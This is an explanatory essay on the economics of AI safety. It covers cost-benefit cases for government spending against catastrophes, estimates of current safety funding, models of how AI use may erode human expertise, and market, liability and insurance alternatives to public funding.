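In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States is such a country. Many earlier arguments for preventing catastrophes came from longtermists, who give great weight to the people who might live in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using such arguments in a democracy. Many voters reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And anyone who accepts that idea should also accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not tolerate. The cost-benefit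 analysis that agencies already apply to road safety avoids both problems.

They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. From published estimates of the risk over the next century (10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

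Their proposed package includes vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under nine billion, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They use the government's lowest value of a life, $7 million, and a steep discount of 7% a year:

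181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pay for itself even if benefits to future generations and foreigners were not counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction and less cautious values for life and time, the benefit would be more than twenty times the cost.

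This result depends on the size of the country. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid. Each country would still have a reason to wait for the others to pay.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and pandemic work accounts for most of the rest. The package could therefore be worthwhile even if the AI spending were not.

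### How well a $10 billion programme would have to work

Break-even analysis can examine the AI part separately. The analyst calculates how well a programme would have to work to cover its cost, rather than estimating how well it would work. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) summarises a study that uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

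On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $10 billion they allow for AI safety and governance would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. To think the spending justified, someone who put the risk from AI at 1% over the decade would have to believe it could remove about 1/650 of that risk, or about 1/65 if they put the risk at 0.1%.

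A programme could also break even without preventing any catastrophe. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars each may become a normal part of using AI, and that enough of them could cancel out much of its benefit. Preventing a hundred accidents costing $100 million each would cover the $10 billion. Evidence on such accidents is already accumulating, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But companies already have commercial reasons to prevent many ordinary failures, so a public programme would add value only by preventing those that companies would have let happen.

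### What companies, philanthropists and governments spend now

Totals for current spending on safety are rough. The wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale* gives these estimates for 2025.

| Who spends | Estimate for 2025 ($m) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 400–700 | Studying the inside of models, training on human feedback, testing |
| Philanthropists | 150–250 | Academic research, building up the field, policy |
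| Governments | 100–200 | Standards, evaluation, military work |
| Universities | 50–100 | Research dedicated to safety |

The rows add up to between $700 million and $1.25 billion worldwide. The true total may be lower, because governments and philanthropists fund some university research, and the table may count that money twice. The company figure also depends heavily on what counts as safety. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes chatbots less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful, so developers would pay for much of it even if they had no interest in safety.

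Official American figures mostly cover AI as a whole. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A national commission had recommended $16 billion by then. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. FAS's *Trust Issues* breaks down AI funding by subject at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research. About 6% a year went to robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and about 2% each to fairness and to interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. These percentages don't apply to the whole $3.3 billion, since other agencies have their own priorities. Shulman and Thornley mention one sum specifically for safety, $20 million in National Science Foundation grants in 2023.

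All of these sums are small compared with those that cost-benefit analysis produces. The corrected version of Jones's rough figure is $50 billion a year for the United States alone, at least forty times the estimate for the whole world. Shulman and Thornley allow $10 billion for AI over ten years, or $1 billion a year, which is five to ten times what all governments spent in 2025.

Private donations may narrow the gap even without public money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post that introduces a model of future donations, starts from an estimate that philanthropists hold about $370 billion and could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, only part of which would go to AI safety. These are projections, so they don't belong in a total for current spending, but a government planning a ten-year programme should consider how much of the same work donors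 may fund.

### Assumed effectiveness and uncertain risks

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and in the simulations lets that share vary between 0 and 99%. Shulman and Thornley judge it plausible that their package would lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline case, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar achieves about twenty times as much. Their package covers more dangers, which could explain some of the difference.

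More detailed models still need such assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, moving more of it early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan chose the settings that produce these reductions and did not measure them in a real laboratory. The model is more useful for comparing sources of computing power, such as customers or research on more powerful AI, than for predicting how much safer the world would become.

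The shape of Jones's curve is also doubtful. In the baseline case, after the United States has spent 1% of GDP (about $280 billion) a year on safety for ten years, the next dollar is still 93% as effective as the first. A field that now spends about $1 billion a year would probably run short of good researchers and promising ideas long before it reached that level of spending. *Safety Spending at Scale* similarly argues that beyond some level, the main limits are institutions, clear research directions and the difficulty of the problem.

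This weakens the case for very large sums more than the case for small ones. In about 98% of the runs in Jones's simulations, the best spending is either zero or at least 1% of GDP, because the curve is nearly straight at the start. In reality, a few cheap and very effective projects may be worth funding even if spending 1% of GDP would be a waste.

The risk estimates are opinions too. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of their three, and note that small changes in wording produced implausible changes in researchers' answers to an earlier survey. For pandemics they can use the historical record, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophes. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

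*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) answers that governments already put prices on events with little historical record. The American government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. A price for a hypothetical attack is still a judgement, but other people can check the steps behind it, which they can't do with a bare percentage in a survey. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and spends nothing is still acting as if the benefit of spending were below the cost.

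### From a total to the next grant

Even a correct estimate of the best total amount to spend would not show that a particular grant is worth making, because that estimate is based on the assumption that the money goes to work that lowers the risk. A grant might instead pay for research that a company would have done anyway, or for a method that mainly helps developers build more powerful systems.

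Cost-benefit analysis also becomes hard to use at this scale. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 million grant pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65 million. Almost any applicant could claim a reduction of that size, and no experiment could confirm it, so a funder who relied on this test alone would approve nearly every application.

Funders therefore need more ordinary evidence, such as whether developers adopted a method, whether it worked on systems its inventors had not tried, and the measured returns on past public research. Some grants can produce this evidence. In Jones's model, the best total amount to spend ranges from nothing to trillions of dollars depending on how effective the spending is, so an early grant that tests whether a safety method works could save far more than it costs, even if the method fails.

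## The case that human skill is a commons AI can run down

Tests and safety research both depend on people who can tell when an AI system has got something wrong. Those people need training, and economists were arguing about who pays for it long before AI. In 1964 Gary Becker distinguished specific skills, which are useful only to the current employer, from general skills, which are just as useful to other employers. Knowing one company's filing system is a specific skill. Reading X-rays and auditing accounts are general skills, and so is most of the expertise people need to check AI.

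### Who pays for general training

Becker argued that firms in a competitive labour market won't pay for general training. A trained worker can demand a wage that matches her higher productivity, or leave for a firm that will pay it. Because she keeps the whole gain, she has a reason to pay for the training herself, usually by accepting a low wage while she learns. On this account, poaching does no harm, and workers get too little training only if they can't afford it, for instance because they can't live on a trainee's wage and no bank will lend against their future earnings.

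Many firms do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, trace this to imperfect labour markets. If workers can't easily change jobs, or other firms can't tell how good they are, training raises their productivity by more than their wages, and the employer keeps the difference. But when a trained worker does move, the new employer gets the difference.

Suppose training an analyst costs $20,000 and raises the value of her work by $30,000 over her career. Her wages rise by only $8,000 in total, and whoever employs her keeps the other $22,000. If there is an even chance that she leaves soon after the training, her current employer can expect to gain $11,000. Together, the two of them expect $19,000 from training that costs $20,000, so they don't go ahead, although the training would be worth $10,000 more than it costs. The other $11,000 of the expected gain would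 go to a future employer who has no part in the decision.

*A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition* (Stevens, 1994) showed that this problem is worst at "intermediate" levels of competition for workers. If the analyst could work for only one firm, no other firm could poach her. If many firms competed fiercely for her, she would get the full $30,000 and could pay for the training herself. Between these extremes, firms train too few people and spend too much on skills that are useless at other firms.

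The size of the problem therefore depends on how often people change jobs. Acemoglu and Pischke also built a model in which the same economy can settle into either many resignations and little training or few resignations and much training. German data fit this model better than the theory that firms pay only for training in specific skills. Malcomson, Maw and McCormick (2000) found in *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy* that firms that train workers can increase their profits by offering apprenticeships, even though later employers get some of the benefit for free.

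None of these theories requires AI. They treat training as something a firm or worker decides to buy, but people also learn by working out answers for themselves. AI can reduce this kind of learning without anyone cutting a training budget.

### How AI advice can drain shared knowledge

A doctor needs both general medical knowledge and knowledge of the particular patient. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community whose members need both kinds of knowledge for every decision. They assume that knowledge of the particular case is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted all the symptoms still can't treat a disease without understanding it.

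Studying a case produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program and also learns something that could help other engineers if she posts it on a public forum. Almost all the benefit of posting goes to others, because one person's contribution doesn't noticeably change the shared stock of knowledge she draws on. So she, like everyone else, decides how hard to study based only on the benefit to herself.

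An AI system then starts giving good advice on particular cases. Studying brings people less extra benefit, so they do less of it. Each of them is better off at first, because they get an accurate answer with less work. But they also add less to the shared stock, which needs constant renewal because new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the change from one period to the next with this equation:

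1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

X is the precision of general knowledge now, and X′ is its precision in the next period. Each person's effort is e, the number of people who pool what they learn is I, and λ is the amount of general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² measures how fast the world changes.

Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the community's combined effort adds 5 units of precision in each period. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice halves the effort, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 3.9 if effort stayed at that level. But the stock falls further, because general knowledge is what makes studying a particular case worthwhile, so people study even less as the stock shrinks.

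Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its benefit falls by 1%. If it is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community whose general knowledge falls below it drifts toward having none that is useful, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and above a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much the community knew at the start.

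The number 4 comes from the model's mathematics. When an already small stock falls to a quarter of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth, while the benefit from effort halves. With an elasticity of 4, halving the benefit also cuts people's actual effort to a sixteenth (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), which is just enough to maintain the stock. With a higher elasticity, they make too little effort and the stock keeps shrinking.

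An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and they don't estimate the elasticity for any real profession. They expect it to be lower in medicine, where doctors must complete years of training whatever AI can do. A gradual loss of shared knowledge is therefore more plausible than a collapse. It requires only that people study less when they get good advice and that some of what they no longer learn would have been useful to others.

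### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

In this model, welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. More accurate advice improves decisions directly, but this gain shrinks as accuracy rises. It also reduces the stock of general knowledge, and this loss matters more as the stock gets smaller. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

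The best level of AI accuracy may be close to the level at which collapse becomes inevitable. With an elasticity of 5, it is about 83% of that level for a very large community. A regulator who aimed for it would need a good estimate of the collapse threshold, which nobody has measured.

Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless examine a policy of making AI advice less precise. If general knowledge has fallen too far, a regulator first blocks the advice entirely so that people have to study and rebuild that knowledge. The regulator then allows advice again but adds enough random error to keep its accuracy at the best level. In medicine, this would mean giving patients worse advice than the system could provide in order to benefit future patients. The policy would also be hard to enforce against anyone who could get an undegraded system from abroad.

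Their other remedy is to help people pool what they learn, for example through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, this always raises welfare, because each hour of study helps more people and the larger shared stock of knowledge makes further study more worthwhile. But the returns diminish. In a large community, each tenfold increase in the number of people pooling their knowledge raises the AI accuracy the community can tolerate by only about the same amount.

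Neither remedy subsidizes learning, although economists often recommend subsidies for activities that benefit others. Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on information because AI affects people in their model only through the information it gives them. A subsidy would also be hard to administer, since a government can't easily tell how much thought an engineer puts into a bug before asking an AI system. It is easier to check that a public repository exists and count its users. The model therefore supports public spending on shared stores of knowledge more strongly than it supports paying individuals to study.

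The results depend on what AI contributes to general knowledge. In the main version of the model, AI contributes nothing. If AI also helps people pool their findings, very accurate advice still does harm unless pooling improves enough. If AI produces some general knowledge of its own, the stock of knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. An AI system that could fully replace human discovery would remove the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can already produce novel results where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs.

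### Losing access to the best teachers

A junior banker who fills in financial models for a senior partner also sees how the partner decides which model to trust. Skill like this, which people can't fully write down, is called tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices acquire it only by working beside experts, and later pass it on to novices of their own. Ide cites evidence from a large American company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

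Novices in the model want to learn from the best experts and would pay for the chance, much as Becker expected. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a bank can't seize knowledge if a loan goes unpaid. The most they can offer is to work for nothing. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need less of this labour and take on fewer novices. The experts don't take into account all the future income that the lost places would have produced, because novices can't pay them for it.

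The displaced novices find work with less skilled experts, learn less from them, and have less to teach when they become experts. This damage can occur without any fall in junior employment, so a government that counted only junior jobs would miss it.

Ide illustrates this with an economy in which each expert needs 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, and machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over. By Ide's formulas, output immediately rises by about 68%, because machines do the tasks better and the novices they displace allow more experts to start producing. But growth falls from about 30% to about 10% per period, so after three periods the economy is slightly poorer than without the extra automation. If a period lasts ten years, as the discount rate suggests, the loss takes thirty years to appear. Ide chose these numbers for illustration and did not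 estimate them from data.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it cuts the time experts spend supervising each project, the best experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total, which speeds up growth. New kinds of work that need many junior workers would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where the affected novices end up.

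Public money would have a different use in Ide's model than in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Grants that made it worthwhile for leading experts to take on more novices would address the failure directly. General subsidies for junior jobs might not, because they could place novices with experts who have little to teach.

### A trap that a planner softens but does not remove

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) argues that AI differs from earlier machines, which made many human skills obsolete without obvious harm to society, because AI learns from records of what people do. When people do a task themselves, they add new information to those records. When they delegate it to AI, the records mostly repeat what the AI has already learned, so it has less to learn from. Workers don't pay for this damage to the shared data, so they use AI more than is best for society.

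Delegating work to AI also slows a worker's learning, because people learn by doing. Workers who start with high skill keep practising and become experts. Those who start below a critical level rely on AI and lose skill, and rebuilding it would take too long to be worthwhile in the rest of their career. This splits the workforce into two groups, who may be doing the same job.

Cai sets the model's parameters to match pre-AI wage growth and job turnover and early patterns of AI use. The table compares the market outcome with what would happen if a hypothetical planner chose how much AI each worker used. New workers arrive with a mix of skill levels in one version of the model and all start at the lowest level in the other, as recent graduates might.

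| | New workers have mixed skills | New workers start at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI use under the market (1 = full delegation) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Average AI use under the planner | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Average skill under the market | 20.3 | 16.8 |
| Average skill under the planner | 23.8 | 21.7 |
| Long-run gain in lifetime welfare | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| Gain after counting the transition | about 1.5% | about 0.3% |

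Even the planner leaves a group of low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because they would learn too slowly to make up for the skill they have lost. The planner focuses on workers in the middle, who gain the most from practice and supply the most useful data.

The last row of the table matters most to a government deciding what to do now. Output falls while workers rebuild their skills, which cancels most of the long-run gain. When new workers start at the lowest skill level, the remaining gain is only 0.3%. A real government would probably achieve less, because it can't set every worker's use of AI. This supports preventing skill loss early more than trying to reverse it.

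Better AI makes the problem worse in Cai's model. In the version where everyone starts at the bottom, making AI twenty times as efficient at learning from data raises average AI use from 0.88 to 0.99 under the market, and from 0.39 to 0.61 under the planner. The gain in yearly welfare from intervention triples, from 12.3% to 36.6%, because more efficient AI still can't extract information that nobody put into the data. The test does not cover AI that finds new information without people, which Cai accepts is possible in games, formal mathematics and the prediction of protein structures, where a clear result shows whether an attempt worked. The argument is strongest for work such as clinical assessment or legal strategy, where results come late and people disagree about what they mean.

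### When the loss stays inside the firm

Skill can also decline because of poor management within a single firm, which is a weaker reason for public spending. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a worker whose skill grows with practice and fades as AI takes over the work. A manager decides how much AI the worker uses. In the model, an analyst who uses AI for half of her work ends up with half her potential skill.

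A manager who expects to stay for three years gets the early gains in output and leaves before most of the loss occurs. A worker planning a ten-year career gives the loss more weight. In one illustration, the manager sets AI use at 0.26 where the worker would have chosen 0.14, which leaves the worker's skill 14% lower. If the difference between them is large enough, the worker is worse off over her lifetime than without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

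A worker who decides for herself can't fall into it. She may still let some of her skill go, and may even end up less productive than before, but only because she values the early gains more than the later losses.

A firm's short horizon is not in itself an externality, because the firm's owners bear the cost if a manager's decision loses the firm money five years later. The owners could address this without taxpayers' money by tying bonuses to the later skill of a manager's staff, testing people regularly without AI, or having trainees draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version.

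The harm to the worker is harder to classify. Losing skill may make it harder for her to get another job, and it may matter to her outside work. Caosun and Aral call this harm an externality because the firm ignores it. But unlike a stranger harmed by factory smoke, she has a contract with the firm and can ask for higher pay or threaten to leave. That protects an engineer in a city with many employers much better than one in a company town, so the case for labour protections is stronger where workers have few alternatives.

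Owners may not notice the problem, because output rises whether or not the staff are losing skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole organisation. Unless the organisation runs apprenticeships, its manager values the saved wages at more than ten times the measurable cost of the organisation becoming less adaptable. The remaining costs don't appear in any account the manager sees. Better measurement would help, and firms have reason to pay for it themselves.

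Caosun and Aral study one firm and one worker. They note that if many firms let the same skills decline, the economy loses expertise that no single firm has an incentive to preserve. That further loss is an externality, but their model doesn't estimate it.

### How a profession could lose its future checkers

Lovett examines this wider loss. Suppose a firm saves $60,000 by cutting a junior post, and the missing expertise later costs employers across the profession $200,000. If a thousand firms share that cost equally, the firm that made the cut bears only $200 of it.

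The same incentive existed before AI, and Lovett uses the term "accidental alignment" to explain why professions didn't run out of experts long ago. Firms hired juniors because they needed someone to do junior work, and the juniors became experts along the way, without anyone having to care about the future of the profession. AI can break this link by doing the junior work. It can also weaken the link without removing any jobs, if juniors get finished answers from AI and skip the struggle that would have taught them.

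Lovett thinks people need deep knowledge of a field to supervise AI well. Anyone with some practice can spot an answer that contradicts itself, but it takes an experienced analyst to see that a risk estimate with flawless arithmetic starts from a bad assumption. If AI takes over the work that gives analysts this experience, the field will lose the people who could catch such mistakes.

The argument applies only under certain conditions:

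- AI does the tasks on which novices used to learn. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed, because people learn them largely through physical practice.
- Novices can't easily learn the same things outside a job. If a university course works as well, a profession can survive the loss of junior posts.
- Employers depend on a shared pool of experts, can't keep other employers from drawing on it, and can stop its renewal by cutting junior posts.

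Even where these conditions hold, some professions are safer than others. Strict licensing, strong professional associations and the risk of visible disasters push employers to keep training people. Work that divides easily into separate tasks is more exposed. Lovett therefore expects more trouble in software, financial analysis and legal research than in medicine or engineering. Work can also be organised so that AI makes people attempt a problem first and then defend their answer, which may build skill.

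A shortage of experts might correct itself. Their pay would rise, and novices who expected high pay later would have more reason to accept low wages while they learned. Employers who expected to need experts would have more reason to train novices. Caosun and Aral leave open whether these adjustments would be enough.

Time is the main obstacle. Lovett estimates that training decisions take 5 to 20 years to affect the supply of experienced workers. If firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the shortage would appear between about 2030 and 2045. Until then, firms would still find plenty of experts, all trained under the old system, and by the time pay rose there might be too few left to teach the next generation. Novices would also need to foresee the shortage and be able to live on low wages for years. Rising pay should therefore reduce the problem, but it may do so late and help people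 without savings least.

### If AI no longer needs checking

The most serious objection to protecting human skill is that AI may stop needing human checkers. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people who review its work, paying to train more reviewers could be a waste. Lovett assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight where mistakes have serious consequences, but accepts that with fully reliable AI, the problem would be lost jobs instead of lost expertise. Caosun and Aral also accept that full automation is better in the long run once AI alone outproduces a fully skilled worker by a large enough margin, even though the worker's skill falls to zero. They expect this to happen with data entry and routine letters.

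The objection is strongest where answers are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof however few mathematicians understand it. It is harder to establish that AI has become reliable in medicine or law, because someone has to judge its work, and judging it well may require the skill that is supposed to be unnecessary. Long records of results could partly replace that judgement, though a record of ordinary cases is weak evidence about unusual ones.

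Even a very reliable AI system may sometimes fail, so human skill has value as a reserve. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its worker but sometimes can't do the job alone. The firm can give the worker some of the work, accepting lower output now to preserve her skill for when the AI fails. Firms therefore have their own reason to maintain this reserve.

Firms may stop paying to keep experts in practice sooner than society would want. Suppose keeping an expert in practice costs a firm $100,000 a year. If the AI fails, the expert prevents $5 million of losses to the firm and $10 million of losses to other people. The firm will pay for the expert if the yearly chance of failure is above 2%. Counting everyone's losses, the expert is worth keeping if the chance is above about 0.67%. As AI becomes more reliable, the chance of failure passes through the range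 between these two figures, where the firm no longer pays for the expert but society would still benefit from keeping one. Below about 0.67%, the expert costs more than the losses they would be expected to prevent. As with safety research, making firms pay for the harm they cause could narrow this gap without public money.

Lovett calls this gap the Human Reserve Paradox and compares the reserve to insurance, whose value shows only in a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer can often rely on most of its customers not claiming in the same year, while many firms may use the same AI model and could all need experts at once. A firm that planned to hire outside help would then have to compete with all the others for it.

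Using a second AI system as a checker may not solve this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that AI systems may share errors, so that one misses another's mistake. The paper proposes that governments pay for realistic simulators in which experts in fields such as cybersecurity, emergency response and infrastructure operation practise handling emergencies. This would extend the support governments already give to training in aviation, medicine and defence.

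Such a reserve could be much smaller than today's professions, so the reserve argument doesn't justify keeping every junior post that AI could replace. The right size depends partly on how quickly people can recover a lost skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years by practising. If that were typical, a modest reserve could do the essential work while others retrained. But people who never learned a skill need teachers, so a reserve meant to last longer than one generation has to keep admitting novices.

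## The case for provision without the state

The shortages described so far arise because people who pay for a shared good capture too little of its benefit. Taxes are one way to fix that, but customers can also reward safe products, courts and insurers can make risk expensive, companies can share costs in a club, and users can agree on rules for a commons. Each alternative has worked in some industry, and none needs a government to pay for research or tests.

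### Safety as a selling point

Since customers prefer chatbots that don't make things up, competition can push companies to make AI safer. In Tsoy's model of this effect, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The language model cuts each agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency pays for these mistakes in lost reputation or penalties, and it can reduce them by buying extra safety training. It chooses the amount of training, k, that minimises

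Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk

The provider's own safety training is n, and ρ measures how well that training carries over to the agency's work. The price of a unit of training is λ, the penalty for mistakes is b, and β measures how quickly mistakes fall as training increases. A represents competition and measures how sensitive the agency's profit is to its costs. An agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals. It counts all of that business as a gain, but for the industry much of it is a transfer between firms. Competing firms therefore buy more safety than would maximise their joint profit.

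Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect is if doubling safety training halves avoidable accident costs and the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). With two firms, each model gets about 1.3 times as much safety training as would maximise joint profit, and with five, about 1.9 times as much.

However, more rivals don't necessarily make products safer. If the market stays the same size, each of the five firms has a smaller business to protect than each of the two, and gives its model about 20% less safety training. The five firms exceed the industry's preferred level of safety training by more than the two do, but only because that level falls even more than actual training does.

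The provider has weaker incentives. Its training improves every firm's product, but in the main version of the model it bears none of the accident costs and gains only by charging more for access. If it sells subscriptions, obtains half of the gain through bargaining and has a ρ of 0.5, it does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that subsidising the provider could help. A minimum safety standard would also raise the total, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

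Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the argument that safety is a selling point is weakest, and the model's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Customers can look up public rankings of how often chatbots make things up, but a company that builds an AI system into its whole business may find the risks hard to judge. To reassure buyers, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to cover certain customers' legal costs if their AI products infringe copyright. Such a promise is believable because the seller loses money if the product is bad, but it does not protect other people the product might harm.

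### Liability and the mutual insurer

Courts can protect third parties by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers would then probably buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to reduce accidents. An insurer can charge careless clients more, refuse to cover those who don't take certain precautions, or pay for safety research. But insurance can also make clients less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

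*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the good effect outweighs the bad one, and proposes a law for the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The article's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article. The law would require each developer to insure itself for perhaps $2 billion or more against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

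The proposal would make insurance compulsory for developers, but ordinary insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million of cover. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, though the proposal would not strictly require one. If they could not agree on one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

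A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have a reason to fund research that none of them would fund alone. Suppose a safety method costs $60 million to develop and would cut expected claims by $25 million at each of five developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $35 million, and so would an insurer that covered only one of the five. A mutual that insured all five would save $125 million in claims, a net gain of $65 million. Members could also lend it engineers, as American nuclear plants do with their industry's own safety body.

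The nuclear industry is the main precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners saw that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the industry acted only after an accident, and federal regulators who could revoke a plant's licence always backed the arrangement.

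A mutual also has little financial reason to fund research that prevents losses it would not cover. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth $2 billion to society, but a mutual that would pay out at most $2 billion saves only $20 million in expected claims. Its members would contribute more to protect their own assets and reputations, but probably not enough to close the gap. Trout also doubts that an insurer would pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products, and writes that public grants "remain essential".

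An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge that by the industry's usual practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then save money by keeping that practice lax. Strict liability removes this incentive because a company must pay even if it was careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends strict liability for certain catastrophes. It also suggests having the rest of the industry compensate victims when paying would bankrupt the developer responsible.

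### What liability and insurers leave out

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it cannot solve the public-good problem in safety research. Liability makes a developer pay for the risks it creates, but does not compensate the developer when other companies copy its safety method. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy to address this problem.

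Weil also proposes adding punitive damages after smaller accidents to deter related harms too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in a way that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million, which is the $100 billion multiplied by its probability. This would give developers a reason to prevent the larger disaster, but only if smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate the odds.

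Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because they did little to make computer networks safer. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers judged clients by questionnaires that missed technical details and based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security often paid no less. They did not foresee the jump in claims for ransomware (attacks that lock up data until the victim pays) in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. AI incidents may be even harder to observe, since a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI.

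Trout answers that even a crude premium makes a risky activity more expensive, so companies do less of it. An insurer that cannot measure how careful a developer is can still charge more for a system with a hundred times as many users. This is a fair point about how much AI companies deploy, but it does not extend to safety research, because a premium that ignores safety measures gives developers no reason to invent better ones.

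Insurers don't seem eager for the role. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, including random losses, a limit to the worst case and a premium both sides can accept. Catastrophic AI risks fit these conditions badly. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their coverage. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, thinks the United States needs new policies to develop a healthy market in AI insurance. However, an employee of one AI insurance start-up, in an account published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes several such companies competing to help insurers price the risk.

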